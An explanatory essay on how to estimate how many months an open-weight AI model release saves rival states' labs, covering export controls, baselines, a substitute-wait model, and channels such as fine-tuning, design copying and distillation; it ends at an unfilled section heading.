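# Estimating how much an open AI model release speeds up a rival state's AI labs

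## Open-weight releases, rival labs and the question of time saved

An open-weight release publishes an AI model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone, including labs in rival states, can download, run and modify the model. When an American company publishes a strong model, a Chinese lab can run it the same day, study its design and use it to build its own models. The time this saves the lab is called the counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier the lab reaches a given capability than it would have without the release. For example, if a lab trains a model of a certain standard in June and would otherwise have done so in October, the release has saved it four months.

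Nobody can observe the October date, because it is when the event would have happened if the developer had not released its weights. An analyst has to estimate it from trends, records of what labs took, and judgement.

### How a language model is made

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is a fixed recipe for combining the weights with an input text to produce an output text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts billions or even trillions of them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

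In pre-training, the first stage, the developer collects trillions of words of text from web pages, books and computer code, and a program feeds it through the model piece by piece. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. For a large model, thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

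Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Engineers train it further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing software. A checking program, a human rater or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, rely heavily on this method.

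The weights are the product of all this work, so someone who downloads them gets the result without having bought the chips, cleaned the data or paid for the failed experiments. The download does not supply the ability to repeat the work at a higher level for the next model. Much of the disagreement over how far a release helps a rival is about whether a lab learns to build a better model by having a good one.

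### What a release contains and leaves out

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a reasonable example of an open-weight release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, names the main components of the architecture and links to a licence and a technical report. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. That is about half a byte per weight. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of the network, so only 104 billion weights are active at any one time.

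Digital Trends also reports that Moonshot held back its complete training data and parts of the training process. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data, and that many releases described as open include neither. This is why some computer scientists insist on the term "open weight" rather than "open source", which in software means that everything needed to rebuild the program is public.

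Running a published model still takes hardware, though far less than training it. K3 needs a server with many processors. Meta's Muse Spark Open, a smaller model released in October 2026, runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

Estimates of a release's effects also need to account for the developer's inability to take the model back or see who uses it. Özcan and colleagues describe open weights as having "no undo button". They say licence terms offer little protection, citing allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military purposes that the licence forbade. No central source records where open models run, so Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, rely on download counts and the number of modified versions that people upload. A company that sells access through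 an application programming interface (API), a paid connection to a model on its own servers, keeps logs and can cut customers off. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide shortly after a government order (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), but Meta could not do the same with Llama.

### Chip controls and free weights

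On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted China's ability to buy or manufacture certain high-end chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), presented the rules as a protection of national security. Labs train large models on advanced chips, so the restriction also affected Chinese AI development generally. The rules did not cover model weights, which American firms began to publish within months. Many Chinese labs at first built on Meta's Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues note.

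Chip controls work by making computation scarce in China, but a published model contains the results of computation already done in the United States. NTIA, a sister agency of the bureau that runs the chip controls, warns in *Geopolitical Considerations* that countries of concern would not need the same investment in semiconductors to have models that perform about as well. Their companies could spend the savings on products, and their governments could move subsidies to training talent or to other technologies. Their engineers could also learn about architecture and training methods from the models.

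NTIA also sees advantages. Other countries might adopt American models instead of Chinese ones, and cooperation with allies might become easier. The agency says the amount by which American open models support AI development in rival countries "is unknown".

American export law has mostly not restricted published weights. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, but it exempted published models, an exemption that the essay *The open weight paradox* criticizes. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the exemption gave other countries an incentive to move towards open models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The June 2026 order to Anthropic concerned models that the company had never published. In November 2026 the government returned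 to restricting access to computing power, issuing rules on remote access to advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes them as the latest step in limiting Chinese training.

### The main releases

- February 2023: Meta releases Llama to researchers who apply for it, and copies of the weights spread online soon afterwards.
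- July 2024: Meta publishes Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, publishes its reasoning model R1. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffers what Meinhardt and colleagues record as the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.
- August 2025: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, which *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of research papers, lists as the company's counterpart to Google's open-weight Gemma.
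- July 2026: Moonshot AI announces Kimi K3 on July 16 and releases the weights on July 27, by the dates in Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) calls it the world's largest open-weight model.
- October 2026: Meta publishes Muse Spark Open on October 15, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's head of AI calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date, as Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports.

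### Why a lag is not an acceleration

Commentators on the AI race usually describe the gap between competitors as a lag, meaning the time between one group's first model at a certain level and another's. Özcan and colleagues, for instance, cite a 2024 finding by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Analysts can work out such figures from release dates and test scores. However, a short lag between the United States and China does not show how much American releases sped up Chinese labs, as an invented case illustrates.

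Suppose that in January 2027 an American company publishes the first model to reach some level of programming skill. If a lab in a rival state finishes training an equally skilled model in October 2027, the lag is nine months.

Now suppose the lab had ordered its chips in 2025, collected its own data and settled its design before the American model appeared. Its engineers downloaded the release, ran some comparisons and changed nothing. They would still have finished in October 2027 without the release, so the acceleration is zero.

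Or suppose that the lab had no working model of its own, so it trained the American weights further on new data and reached the level in October 2027. Without the release, it would have spent the spring on a failed training run and the following winter waiting for chips, and would have reached the level in October 2028. The release sped the lab up by twelve months, and most of what the lab achieved depends on it. An outsider who knows only the two dates, January and October 2027, sees the same nine-month gap in both cases.

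The dates in the example are for when the lab can train such a model itself. It could run the American model from January onwards, and for some purposes, such as giving a military office a capable programming assistant, that access is the gain that matters. A release can also give a rival quick access while slowing its own development. NTIA expects some foreign developers to use American models instead of building their own, and it counts the money they save as a benefit to them. But a lab that gives up pre-training because a free model is good enough may find two years later that it has lost the staff who knew how to do it. An estimate of the time saved therefore has to allow for a negative answer.

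Changes in the lag also don't reliably show how much releases help the rival. If the lag shrinks from twelve months to nine, a release may be the cause, but so could smuggled chips, better engineers or a slower year at the leading American firms, equally plausibly. Releases could also have a large effect even if the lag stays the same for years, because the rival might have fallen further behind without them.

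The time saved also depends on what else the rival could have used. The lab could still have studied the model's outputs if the American company had sold access through an API instead. If a competitor had published a similar model in March, the January release would have saved the lab two months at most. By December 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A Chinese lab therefore has good alternatives at home, and one more American release may save it very little time.

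### Who needs the number

A developer needs to estimate the speedup before releasing a model, when it can still decide whether to release it but can only forecast how the rival will respond. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg presented open weights as critical to challenging Chinese open models. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, Muse Spark Open passed release criteria derived from the company's own safety framework. The same release could win users from Chinese models and also speed up Chinese labs. To weigh these effects, a company needs to estimate how much the particular model it is about to publish would speed up Chinese labs, given what they already have.

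Governments have to decide whether to restrict open weights for whole classes of models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported in August 2026 that some officials in Washington had considered restrictions while others had praised open weights. Governments can usefully compare the time that releases save rival labs with the delay that chip controls impose. Suppose, using invented figures, that the controls delay Chinese labs by a year. If American releases save those labs two weeks, restricting the releases would add almost nothing to the delay and would sacrifice the benefits that NTIA lists. If the releases save them eight months, they undo most of the controls' effect. The case for restrictions depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

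Analysts need an estimate of the time saved to judge claims about what has helped Chinese labs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese labs had applied Llama's architecture and training process to models of similar performance. This is evidence of borrowing, but it doesn't show when those labs would have had such models anyway. Claims that American restrictions helped Chinese labs have the same gap. Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted* that American chip controls forced Chinese companies into efficient open models and acted as a "massive stimulus for innovation". They may be right about the motive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Scientific American interviewed, thinks scarce computing power makes open release more attractive to Chinese labs, though he doesn't think it explains their whole strategy.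 But a stimulus implies that the labs are further along than they would have been with all the chips they wanted, and Shao and Graylin don't estimate how far along they would have been in that case.

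## Stating exactly what is to be estimated

If T₁ is the date on which a rival reaches a capability with the release, and T₀ is the date on which it would have reached it without, the counterfactual acceleration is

T₀ − T₁

The result is negative if the release slows the rival down. An analyst can sometimes look up T₁ afterwards but always has to estimate T₀, so the answer should be a range or a set of probabilities.

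Before subtracting, the analyst has to specify what the developer released, who the rival is, which capability counts and at what level, and what would have happened instead. A usable question might be how many months sooner China's best-funded lab can train a model that solves half the problems in a named programming test because Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 instead of only selling access to the model. Changing any part of that question can change the answer by months.

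### What the developer released

A release can include weights, a paper on how the developer trained the model, computer code and data. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, treat these as separate assets and ask who can access each one, for what purposes and from when. Weights let an engineer run the model within a week, while a paper may save a research team months of failed experiments.

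The parts can also come out at different times. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) recommends recording four dates for every model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a particular actor has the model working. For Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, the announcement and the weights came on the same day. Kimi K3's weights came eleven days after its announcement. For the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the gap was 264 days, so an analyst who dated the weights from the announcement would include almost nine months when the public did not have them.

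### Using a model and being able to train one

A rival can reach a capability by running someone else's model or by training its own. The access gain is how much sooner the rival can use the capability by running the released model. The development gain is how much sooner the release lets the rival's labs train their own model with that capability. A release can produce a large access gain and no development gain.

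After the download, access depends on hardware and skill. *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, an essay on the open models of 2022, estimated that renting enough hardware to run one copy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, cost $10 an hour. It also gave a rough guess that about 5,000 people in the world had the skill to do this, with a range from 100 to 45,000. The essay says that deploying such models costs less than developing them, except for the most commercially successful ones, whose owners use far more computation to run them than they used to build them. That exception was added in a correction in February 2023. An estimate of the access gain therefore has to state how much the model will be used. A ministry that wants one assistant for a few analysts might have it within weeks of the release, but a ministry that wants one for every civil servant may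 wait a long time for the chips.

The capability also needs a threshold. The Hindustan Times article *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (July 2026) cites a Mozilla report comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones. The open-weight models remained behind in reasoning and in complex work with software tools, but users widely saw them as good enough for many tasks. If the threshold is set at one of those tasks, another release adds almost no access gain, because the rival can already do the task with models it has. If it is set at the complex work, the gain could be several months.

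The access gain makes sense only for things the released model can do. A development gain can also apply to more advanced capabilities than the released model has, since a lab may use what it learned from that model to build a better one.

### Which rival

Kapoor and colleagues, who write about misuse, ask analysts to specify which actors they mean and what resources those actors have, because a lone hacker works differently from a state-backed group. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues for profiling likely adversaries before a release. An estimate of time saved also needs to specify which labs it covers and what resources they have, since "China" includes both companies with thousands of chips and university groups with a few dozen.

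Hardware limits who can use a downloadable model. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators (specialized AI chips), and Commey observes that "downloadable" is still far from "usable" for anyone without such a machine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise expect the misuse risk from the largest open models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because others can't afford to run or modify them.

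The table covers four Chinese users of an imaginary American model released in January 2027. All the dates are invented. Without the release, the best-funded lab would still have finished a comparable model in June and published it in August, when the start-up would have obtained it. The university has to wait until somebody makes a smaller version that fits its servers. The military user needs time for security checks, whichever model it installs.

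| Rival | First use, without and with the release | Access gain | First own model, without and with the release | Development gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-funded lab | June 2027, February 2027 | 4 months | June 2027, May 2027 | 1 month |
| Start-up | August 2027, February 2027 | 6 months | November 2028, March 2028 | 8 months |
| University | October 2027, May 2027 | 5 months | none planned | none |
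| Military user | December 2027, April 2027 | 8 months | none planned | none |

The question of how much this release sped up China can correctly be answered with anything from zero to eight months. The best-funded lab's development gain of one month is the relevant figure for questions about the frontier of Chinese AI, while the eight months in the last row applies to questions about military use in 2027.

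### Which no-release baseline

The no-release baseline is the alternative world used to estimate T₀. Kapoor and colleagues say that analysts can measure the added risk of an open release against the status quo or other baselines, including hypothetical ones such as a release through an API. Analysts face the same choice of baseline when they measure time instead of risk.

In the first case, the company would otherwise have sold hosted access. A rival that can open an account could then have used the model from the first day, so the weights add little for permitted work and more for work that the provider forbids or would notice. The 2022 essay lists the limits that OpenAI placed on GPT-3 customers: no access to the weights, a review of each application, and a cap on speed. A military user would probably have failed the review. But Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a provider's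 safeguards work, and if the user could have evaded them with a false name, the weights add less to its access.

The realistic alternative to publishing the weights this month is often to publish them later, since the company can't take them back once they are published. The access gain then can't exceed the delay, provided that the model takes as long to set up in either case.

A baseline of full secrecy usually gives the largest estimate, because it also removes the announcement and any chance to study the model's answers. These can matter a good deal. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). DeepSeek could not have built on o1's weights, which OpenAI had not published, but it knew that a reasoning model was possible and roughly what one could do. A rival would lack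 that knowledge under full secrecy but still have it under hosted access.

The baseline should also include what other developers do. NTIA counts a risk or benefit of open weights as marginal only if it is greater than that from closed models, greater than that from other technology such as search engines, and additional to that from weights already published. An estimate of time saved can apply the last condition directly by counting only what a new release adds to the models a rival can already download.

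The answer depends on whose decision is at stake. Suppose two American companies publish equally good models in the same week, and a Chinese lab would otherwise have waited ten months for anything comparable. Each company can correctly say that its own release saved the lab no time, because the other model was available, but together the releases saved it ten months. A government considering a rule for all American developers should therefore remove both releases from its baseline and leave in the Chinese and French ones, which it can't prevent. If it instead added up the companies' separate estimates, it would wrongly conclude that the two releases saved the lab no time.

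### A model of the wait for a substitute

Commey's paper compares the overall costs and benefits of different release policies, but its account of how long an actor waits for a substitute is useful by itself. A rival without the released model can still get an adequate one by training its own, downloading one from another country, obtaining a leaked copy or stealing one. Each of these routes has a yearly rate. A rate of 0.5 means the chance of success in any short period is 0.5 times the length of that period in years. A rival with only that route would wait two years on average, since 1/0.5 = 2.

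The first route to succeed ends the wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's own training has a rate of 0.5, a foreign release 0.3, and theft or a leak 0.15. The chance that a route with rate r has produced nothing after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. If the routes don't affect each other, the chance that all three have produced nothing is the product of the three chances:

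e^(−0.5t) × e^(−0.3t) × e^(−0.15t) = e^(−0.95t)

The rates add up to a total, λ. Here λ is 0.95 a year, Commey's illustrative value for a sophisticated adversary. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 1.05 years.

Now suppose the developer publishes its weights today and the rival needs a time d to get them working. With the release, the rival has the capability after d, or earlier if a substitute turns up first. If T is the wait for a substitute, the gain is T − d when T is longer than d, and zero otherwise. The chance that the rival is still waiting at time d is e^(−λd). Because the rates are constant, a rival that is still waiting then faces the same average further wait as it did at the start, 1/λ. Multiplying the two gives

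expected gain = e^(−λd) / λ

This formula, which Commey doesn't give, follows from the paper's rule that an actor gets the capability at the earlier of the two times.

With λ = 0.95 and no delay, the expected gain is 1/0.95 years, or about 12.6 months. If the rival needs three months to get the model running, the chance that it still has no substitute by then is e^(−0.95 × 0.25), or 79 percent, and the expected gain falls to about 10 months. With a nine-month delay, the longest Commey tries, the expected gain is about 6 months.

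Another route makes a much bigger difference. Suppose other labs start publishing comparable models often enough to add a route with a rate of 4, which by itself would mean an average wait of three months. The total becomes 4.95, and the gain with no delay drops from 12.6 months to about 2.4. With a three-month delay it is only about three weeks. (For a rival that already holds an adequate substitute, the gain is zero.)

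The formula also works for other baselines. If the developer would otherwise have published the weights six months later, the expected gain with λ = 0.95 and no delay is (1 − e^(−0.95 × 0.5)) / 0.95 years, or about 4.8 months. The gain is less than six months because the rival might find a substitute during those six months.

All of these figures are access gains. The release produces a development gain only if it raises the rate at which the rival's own training succeeds. If that rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 a year, the average time to a home-made model falls from 24 months to 20, a gain of four months.

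An average can mislead because the waits vary widely. With λ = 0.95, the mean wait is 12.6 months, but half of the waits last less than nine months and about one in seven lasts more than two years. Anyone who quotes 12.6 months should say that it is a mean.

More importantly, 0.95 is an assumed value that nobody has measured. Commey calls the values illustrative and says that the time sophisticated actors need to obtain a substitute is one of the quantities that remain unmeasured. In the paper's main sensitivity test, the adversary's rate ranges from about 0.1 to 3.6 a year. With no delay, that range corresponds to expected gains between three months and more than nine years. The formula helps show which inputs matter and by how much, but their values have to come from elsewhere.

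### Where the model's assumptions fail

A constant rate means that a lab a year into a project is no closer to finishing than on its first day. This may be roughly right for theft or a lucky leak, but it describes a planned training run poorly. Suppose a lab is certain to finish its own model between ten and fourteen months from now, with every date equally likely and an average wait of twelve months. If a released model takes nine months to get working, it saves the lab three months on average. With the same average wait and delay, the formula gives 5.7 months, nearly twice as much. Commey suggests replacing the constant rate with a Weibull distribution, in which the rate can rise or fall over time. That would suit a training project better, but it would require an estimate of how quickly the rate rises.

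Rates can also change suddenly: an estimate from December 2024 would have been out of date by the end of January 2025, after DeepSeek published R1. Commey says that R1's publication made several kinds of actor more likely to obtain an adequate substitute, and recommends reviewing a release decision whenever new foreign weights appear.

The model also treats the routes as independent, and Commey acknowledges that it does not account for shocks that affect several of them at once. A chip shortage, for example, slows a lab's own training and also makes a stolen or downloaded model harder to run. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, an essay on how models like GPT-3 spread, concludes that getting enough computing power was the largest obstacle until May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B, a model of similar size. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese labs face the same difficulty today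 because of American chip restrictions.

Suppose a rival has two routes to a substitute, each equally likely to be fast, with a rate of 1 a year, or slow, with a rate of 0.2. If the routes' speeds are independent, the average wait is 14 months. If a single chip shortage determines whether both are slow or both are fast, the average wait is 18 months, because a fast route can no longer make up for a slow one. An analyst who assumes independence would therefore underestimate the gain from an immediately usable release by four months. But the shortage would probably delay the released model as well, which would reduce the gain. In the slow case, the rival waits 30 months on average for a substitute, and if the release takes six months to get running, the gain is about 25 months.

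Routes can interfere with each other in less obvious ways. A lab that expects a good foreign release next spring may delay its own training run, so a higher rate on one route would lower the rate on another. Commey's actors don't learn from each other either, although a published model clearly can teach a lab something about building its own.

The last assumption is that a substitute is either adequate or not, although real models differ by degrees. According to the 2022 essay, OPT-175B, which Meta built as a replica of GPT-3, scored about two percentage points lower on average across 14 tests. Whether it is an adequate substitute depends on whether two points matter for the job. If the analyst counts it as adequate, the estimated gain from later getting GPT-3 itself is zero, and if not, the gain is the full wait. A small change in the threshold for adequacy can therefore move the estimate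 from zero to a year. The best remedy is probably to estimate the gain at several thresholds and report all the results.

### Errors of framing

Comparing the release with a world in which nobody publishes anything inflates the estimate, because it removes the route through other developers' models from the formula. With the rates used above, removing that route, which has a rate of 4, raises the gain from 2.4 months to 12.6, although the release is the same. That baseline is right only for the historical question of how much open publication as a whole has helped a rival. Neither Meta nor the American government can create that world by withholding a model.

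The lag is different from the gain, though figures for the lag are easy to find. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommends that the government track how long capabilities take to appear in open models after they appear in leading closed ones. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Such a figure can help estimate one input, the rate at which comparable open models appear, but Commey distinguishes it from the time a particular actor needs to get a working substitute.

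Analysts can also mistakenly attribute the effect of a technical report to the model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's technical report together with its weights, so a lab that improved in the following months could have learned from either. Whether to count the report's effect depends on the baseline, which is what Moonshot would have done otherwise. Suppose the two together save a lab five months, and reading the report alone would have saved three. Then the release saved the lab two months if Moonshot would have published the report anyway, and five if it would have published neither. The Center for a New American Security's statement about Chinese labs and Llama has the same weakness, since a lab can learn a good deal about a model's architecture and training process from a technical paper.

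## The ways a release can speed up a rival lab

To build its own model, a lab pays for computation, runs experiments to settle the design, employs people to prepare data and write software, and waits for chips to arrive and training runs to finish. A release can reduce all of this spending, work and waiting, in different ways for different labs. A university might save the whole cost of pre-training, while a company with a strong model of its own might skip a few experiments. Several of these ways also work with a closed model or a published paper, so an analyst can't credit the time they save to the weights.

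### Starting from the published weights

A lab can load the published weights and continue training them instead of training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning uses a fairly small set of examples, such as legal questions with good answers in Chinese. Continued pre-training uses much more new text and can add knowledge of another language or field. Because the model can already write sentences and computer code, the lab pays only for the additional training.

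Engineers can also change the model's size. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each performing one round of calculation. Engineers can enlarge the model by duplicating some of the layers and training the taller stack until the copies perform different calculations. They can also prune it by removing the parts that affect the output least, then retraining the rest to recover most of the lost accuracy.

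The later stages of training can be cheap for a lab that already has a strong base model. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the main reinforcement learning runs and the preparation of fine-tuning data used 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the pre-training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trial runs on smaller models. A lab that downloaded an equally good base model could skip the pre-training but would still need its own trial runs.

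Whether the later stages of training work at all can also depend on the base model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. They showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, and the 32-billion-parameter model came from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. A lab that can't afford to pre-train a model that large can start this kind of training sooner if another lab publishes one.

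A rival lab that builds on a released model inherits its design as well as its abilities, and saves nothing if its own base model is better. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) found that continued pre-training and compression always require access to the weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models through an API, but customers have little control over the method.

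### Copying the design

Before a large training run, a lab has to choose an architecture, including the number and width of the model's layers and how the model keeps track of word order. It also needs a recipe, which covers the data mix, the order of training stages and settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A poor choice can waste months of computation, so labs train many smaller models to compare the options. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI labs spend most of their computing budgets on experiments.

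A developer that publishes a model's weights also has to reveal its architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing it. The training recipe can stay secret, because the weights don't record the learning rate or the training texts. Other labs learn those things from technical papers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the learning rate, the number of answers the model attempted per question (16) and how often the engineers replaced the reference copy of the model used to keep training stable (every 400 steps).

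The same paper describes two methods that failed. DeepSeek tried to score each step of the model's reasoning separately, but its engineers found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from Go-playing programs that explores many possible continuations, but found there were too many to search well. A lab that reads this can avoid repeating the experiments, even without the model's weights. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the methods can't work, so the lab might also drop an idea too early.

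Meinhardt and colleagues describe Chinese labs as building on Llama, which they could do in two ways that save very different amounts. A lab that trains Llama's weights further avoids most of the cost of pre-training. A lab that copies only the architecture and starts from random weights still pays for all of its pre-training, but doesn't have to search for a design that works.

Epoch AI reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that a lab has plenty left to work out even when it borrows designs. The figures don't measure how much more computation the companies would have used with nothing to copy. Copying probably saves the most for a lab training its first big model, since an experienced lab has already settled most of the basic choices.

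### Using the model as a teacher

In distillation, a lab trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the technique to work in 2006 on compressing large models into small ones. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained student models to match the probability the teacher assigned to each possible output. Today labs also use the word for training on text the teacher has written, which gives the student less information than the probabilities do.

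For example, suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns 80 percent to Canberra, 15 percent to Sydney and 5 percent to Melbourne, while the student assigns 50, 30 and 20 percent. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the teacher's probability for each word and p is the student's, it is

D = Σ q ln(q/p)

= 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) ≈ 0.20

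D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The training program calculates D at every token and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

A lab that can see only the teacher's text learns that the teacher wrote "Canberra" this time. Distillation then becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The student would need many samples to learn that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, whereas the full probabilities show this at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore calls recording the full probabilities the most data-efficient method for a lab with unrestricted access to the teacher. Most leading closed models don't provide these probabilities.

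A lab can also use a larger model's full probabilities to correct a smaller model's own writing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models in two phases. The small models first learned from text written by larger ones. They then wrote their own answers, and the training program moved their probabilities at each token towards those a larger model gave for the same answer. This trains the small model on the mistakes it actually makes. Alibaba owned both models, but a lab that has downloaded another developer's weights can do the same with that developer's model.

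Learning from a teacher model can be much faster than trial and error. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports using an 8-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 10 percent to over 41 percent within 150 updates of its weights. With reinforcement learning alone, it reached about 25 percent after 150 updates and 35 percent after 240. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher for the task beforehand. A rival can skip that training by using a published teacher, though that model may be less well suited to what the rival wants to teach.

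Most of these methods face a practical obstacle because they require the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reviews some ways around this, but a lab with its own vocabulary still has extra work to do. The lab also needs chips to run the teacher, and DeepSeek's instructions for R1 assume 16 H800s. The advantage that open weights give in distillation may also shrink, because text-only methods are improving. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) develops one in which the student learns from its own answers without access to the teacher's probabilities.

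### When a free teacher saves computation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when distillation is worth using for pre-training. They trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and compared the students with models trained directly on ordinary text. They scored each model on how well it predicted the next token in text it had not seen.

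Distillation gave a better model than ordinary pre-training for the same computation only if two conditions held. The computation used to train the student had to stay below a limit that rose with the student's size. The teacher also had to exist already or have other uses that justified training it.

An open-weight release meets the second condition for everyone who downloads the model, because the developer has already trained the teacher. The first condition limits who benefits. Ordinary training caught up when given enough data or computation, so a lab planning a very long run may gain little from the teacher. A better teacher didn't always help either, because beyond some point the students could no longer imitate it well and got worse. Both findings suggest that a published model is most useful as a teacher for labs that want small or medium-sized models on a limited budget. However,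 the experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones and tested text prediction instead of skills such as programming.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek tested how well reasoning skills transfer by using R1 to teach six smaller models, four from the Qwen family and two from Llama. It fine-tuned each smaller model, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 written samples, roughly three quarters of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, on MATH-500 (a broader and easier set of mathematics problems) and on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

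| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
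| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of its teacher, R1, on AIME, while the 1.5-billion one scored little more than a third as much as R1. On the easier MATH-500 problems, even the smallest student kept most of R1's score. The loss depends on the student's size and the difficulty of the task, so an estimate based on an easy test will exaggerate how much of a released model's ability a rival can transfer. An estimate based on a narrow test can also exaggerate it. The smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9 percent to 9.3 percent, but lost to it on the science questions, 33.8 percent to 49.9 percent.

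DeepSeek ran a separate test that shows what the students would have achieved without R1 better than the scores by size do. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher. That model solved 47.0 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled one. Creating the teaching samples took about 5,000 chip-hours, while the reinforcement learning runs for R1 and its forerunner took about 142,000. A lab that can use another company's reasoning model as a teacher avoids much of that reinforcement learning computation if a somewhat weaker model is good enough.

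None of the student models matched R1 on these tests. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The result is also weaker evidence for the value of open weights than it may seem. *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning the students on text sampled from R1, which a paid service that displayed R1's reasoning would also have supplied. According to a note in Epoch AI's article, the students instead learned from R1's full probabilities, but this doesn't match the paper. The students did need open weights to start from, and those came from Alibaba and Meta.

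### Grading, filtering and unlimited questions

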